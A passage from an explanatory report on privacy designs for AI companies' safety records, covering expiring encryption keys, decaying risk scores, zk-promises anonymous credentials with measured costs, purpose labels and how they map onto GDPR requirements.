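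Key destruction also requires trusting the company not to have copied the key or the readable text. A nightly backup that includes the key would defeat the scheme. The encryption must remain secure for as long as anyone might keep the encrypted records.

A typical key is 32 bytes long, so 30 daily keys take up less than a kilobyte. But if a single key covers everyone's records from one day, the company cannot use it to erase one user's records early or keep one record for an appeal. A separate daily key for each of a million users would take up about 960 megabytes over 30 days, which is still manageable. Separate keys would also help if a court ordered the company to preserve evidence, as in the ChatGPT lawsuit, because it could keep the relevant users' keys and continue erasing everyone else's.

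### A score that shrinks but never disappears

Suppose a company gives a user a risk score of 1 after a worrying conversation on day 1 and reduces the score by 10% a day. On day 31, after 30 reductions, the score is 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04, which is probably too low to affect how the assistant treats her.

Shrinking the score limits how much the old conversation affects her, but it does not delete the record of that conversation. In the number format most computers use, the score would stay above zero for more than 18 years. Someone who knows the rule and the date can also divide 0.042 by 0.9³⁰ to recover the original score of 1.

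Now suppose the company stores each day's signal as a separate entry under that day's key and erases each key after 30 days. To calculate the current score, it decrypts the entries it can still read, reduces each according to its age, and adds them up. On day 31 it erases the key from day 1. If the user has done nothing else worrying, her score is now exactly zero, and only an unreadable entry remains. Even that entry could reveal that she did something worrying on day 1 if the company writes entries only on such days, so it should write one every day or encrypt the index too.

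The company could easily undo this protection by keeping a running total. Each day it would shrink yesterday's total by 10%, add any new signal and encrypt the result under today's key. The company would need only one number, but the day 2 total would include 0.9 of the score from day 1. When the company erases the first key on day 31, it can still read the day 2 total if it has kept it. If it keeps only the latest total, 0.042 of the original score remains, and the company will keep encrypting the remainder under a new key every day.

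The table adds a second, weaker signal of 0.5 on day 20:

| Day | Separate entries, each with a daily key | Running total carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.635 | 0.635 |
| 30 | 0.221 | 0.221 |
| 31 | 0.157 | 0.199 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.027 |

The two methods give the same score for the first 30 days, so tests during that time would not reveal the problem. An auditor would have to read the code or check the score after the first key is destroyed.

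Purpose labels could help here. If every result inherited the earliest deletion date of the data behind it, the company would have to delete the day 2 total along with the day 1 entry. It could still have a total, but would have to recalculate it every day from the surviving entries.

The disadvantage of separate entries is that up to 30 dated numbers reveal more about when a user was in distress than a single total does. The company accepts a more detailed record for 30 days so that the record actually expires afterward.

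### Anonymous credentials and zk-promises

With an anonymous credential, a user can prove that she has permission to use a service without revealing her identity. Punishing her later is difficult, because the service doesn't know whose account to change, and she has every reason to avoid the penalty. Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *zk-promises*, solve this by keeping the account record on the user's own device and forcing the device to update it. Their main example is a Wikipedia editor, but an AI assistant could use the same steps:

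1. The user's device creates a record with her reputation score and any ban. The server stores only a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint that hides the record but would expose unauthorized changes to it.
2. When she sends a request, her device proves that the record is valid and her score is high enough. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.
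3. The device also gives the service a random ticket, known as a callback, for that request.
4. If a reviewer later decides that the request broke the rules, the service posts the ticket on a bulletin board with an encrypted penalty, such as minus three points.
5. Her device looks up its open tickets and applies any penalties it finds.
6. Before her next request, it must prove that it has checked the board recently, for example in the past 24 hours.

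She can't reuse an older version of the record with a better score, because the server accepts each version's serial number only once. If the service never posts a ticket, the ticket expires and her device deletes it.

The service cannot link a user's requests to each other or to her, even if every server and all but one of the other users are malicious. Only the service can ban her or change her score. These guarantees require an anonymous internet connection, such as Tor, and a bulletin board that shows everyone the same contents. In the centralized version, users must also trust the server to run the board correctly, though not to protect their anonymity.

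Her own device is a weaker point because it has to store the open tickets. Someone who seizes it or subpoenas its contents can connect her to recent requests. Shih and colleagues warn that this may make such systems unsuitable for extremely sensitive uses.

### Measured times and costs

Shih and colleagues tested the centralized version on an eight-core desktop computer from 2021. The user's device took 337 milliseconds to prove that she was allowed to act, 571 milliseconds to check one ticket, and 909 milliseconds to do both together. The server verified each proof in 2.81 milliseconds and could handle 268 requests a second in practice. At that rate, a service with a billion requests a day would need about 44 such servers for this task, which is a small expense for a large AI company.

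Users' devices do most of the computing, and the time it takes depends on how long the tickets last. On the English Wikipedia, 90% of rejected edits are undone within five hours, so tickets can expire after a day. A user who made 20 requests a day would then have about 20 open tickets, and checking them would take 11 seconds. If an AI company wanted 30 days to review conversations, the same user would have 600 open tickets, and a full check would take almost six minutes. Checking tickets in batches cut the time by 20% to 40% in one test, but a phone would probably be slower than the test computer.

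The zk-promises software is not ready for real use. *Artiifact (code) for zk-promises* (2025) warns that the code is "full of security vulnerabilities" and only for testing performance.

### Which safety records an anonymous credential could hold

This design suits bans and limits on repeated misuse. The Wikipedia example includes a limit on edits that relaxes over time, so a device could also store a risk score that shrinks by 10% a day. The user could read her score, which would settle whether she has access to it, but an attacker could use a score to learn what the service detects.

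Anonymous credentials are much less suitable for finding patterns across a person's requests. For example, the service could not link one person's question about a toxic chemical to their question about a building's ventilation, and it would have no reason to raise that person's score after either question alone.

The service also couldn't contact a suicidal teenager's parents or tell the police who had threatened an attack, unless the user had given their name in the conversation. Many users reveal such details, so an anonymous account does not make its conversations anonymous.

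Banned users could still open new accounts unless the service checked each person's identity once at registration. Such a check would have made it harder for the Tumbler Ridge attacker to open a second account. Her later requests would not have been linked to the check, however, so the company could have kept her out but not reported her from its account records. A company therefore cannot use this design for conversations it might have to refer to police.

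### Copies, trained models and changes of policy

Each design protects data only while it stays in the system that applies the design. A reviewer can photograph a screen, and a decrypted conversation may remain in an error log. Labels don't carry over to a spreadsheet on an employee's home computer, and destroying a key has no effect on text that somebody saved before it was encrypted.

Data is harder to remove from a trained model. Addae, Rogachova and colleagues (2026), in *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children*, point out that user data may be spread across a model's parameters and temporary stores. Destroying a chat's key doesn't change a classifier that the company has already trained on that chat. The company could retrain the classifier without the chat, or keep expiring records out of training from the start. A purpose label can enforce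 the second option by blocking the training program before it reads those records.

The company can also change the rules. Meta controls who may create, attach or remove a label, but it also maintains the configuration that lists the permitted purposes. Crisis Text Line removed its promise from a web page, and an AI company could just as easily add "suspension" to the permitted uses of suicide flags with one line of configuration, or extend the life of its keys from 30 days to 300.

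Labels still help prevent function creep, because someone has to edit the permitted purposes before a new use will work. That edit can require a second person's approval and leave a public record. This would not stop determined managers, but it would prevent them from claiming that the change was accidental.

### Why a company cannot prove that no copy exists

A company can prove that it has a file by answering questions about the contents. Answering questions can't prove that it has no copy, because a company with a hidden copy could give the same answers. Even the standard for erasing storage, in the July draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), aims to make access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort" and doesn't promise absolute deletion.

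Companies can still make cheating harder. Hardware can create a key internally and log its destruction, and a program in a trusted execution environment could erase keys on a schedule that outsiders can check. A company could also split each key with an independent body, so that nobody could read an old record unless both had kept their halves. An auditor can then verify that the normal process works, but cannot rule out that someone copied a conversation beforehand.

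### Legal requirements the designs can enforce

| GDPR requirement | Purpose labels | Key destruction | Anonymous credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only for permitted purposes | Yes, in every system that checks the labels | No, because any use is possible until the key is gone | Partly, because the service cannot build a history of one user |
| No more data than necessary | Can restrict access but not collection | No | Yes for the account record, but not for the text of conversations |
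| Deletion on time | Can block use after a set date, but the data remains | Yes, for all encrypted copies | Yes for tickets, which expire on the user's device |
| Accuracy | No | No, and it may destroy the evidence for a correction | The user can see her score but cannot correct it herself |

The techniques in these entries depend on legal decisions that somebody has already made. Software can apply a 30-day limit, but it cannot determine whether the company needs 30 days or three. It also cannot decide whether training a detector is compatible with helping the user who wrote the message, or whether an exception in Article 9 covers a suicide flag. If a company listed advertising as a permitted use of those flags, Policy Zones would let the advertising program read them.

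*Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (2026) identifies the same gap in cryptography. It describes secrets that work only for a declared purpose, such as a payment to one merchant, up to a maximum amount and within a set period. The mathematics can rule out a payment to someone else, but the paper treats the match between the declared purpose and what people intended as an assumption, "not a cryptographic property". A regulator examining an AI company would therefore have to review the list of permitted purposes as well as the software that enforces it.
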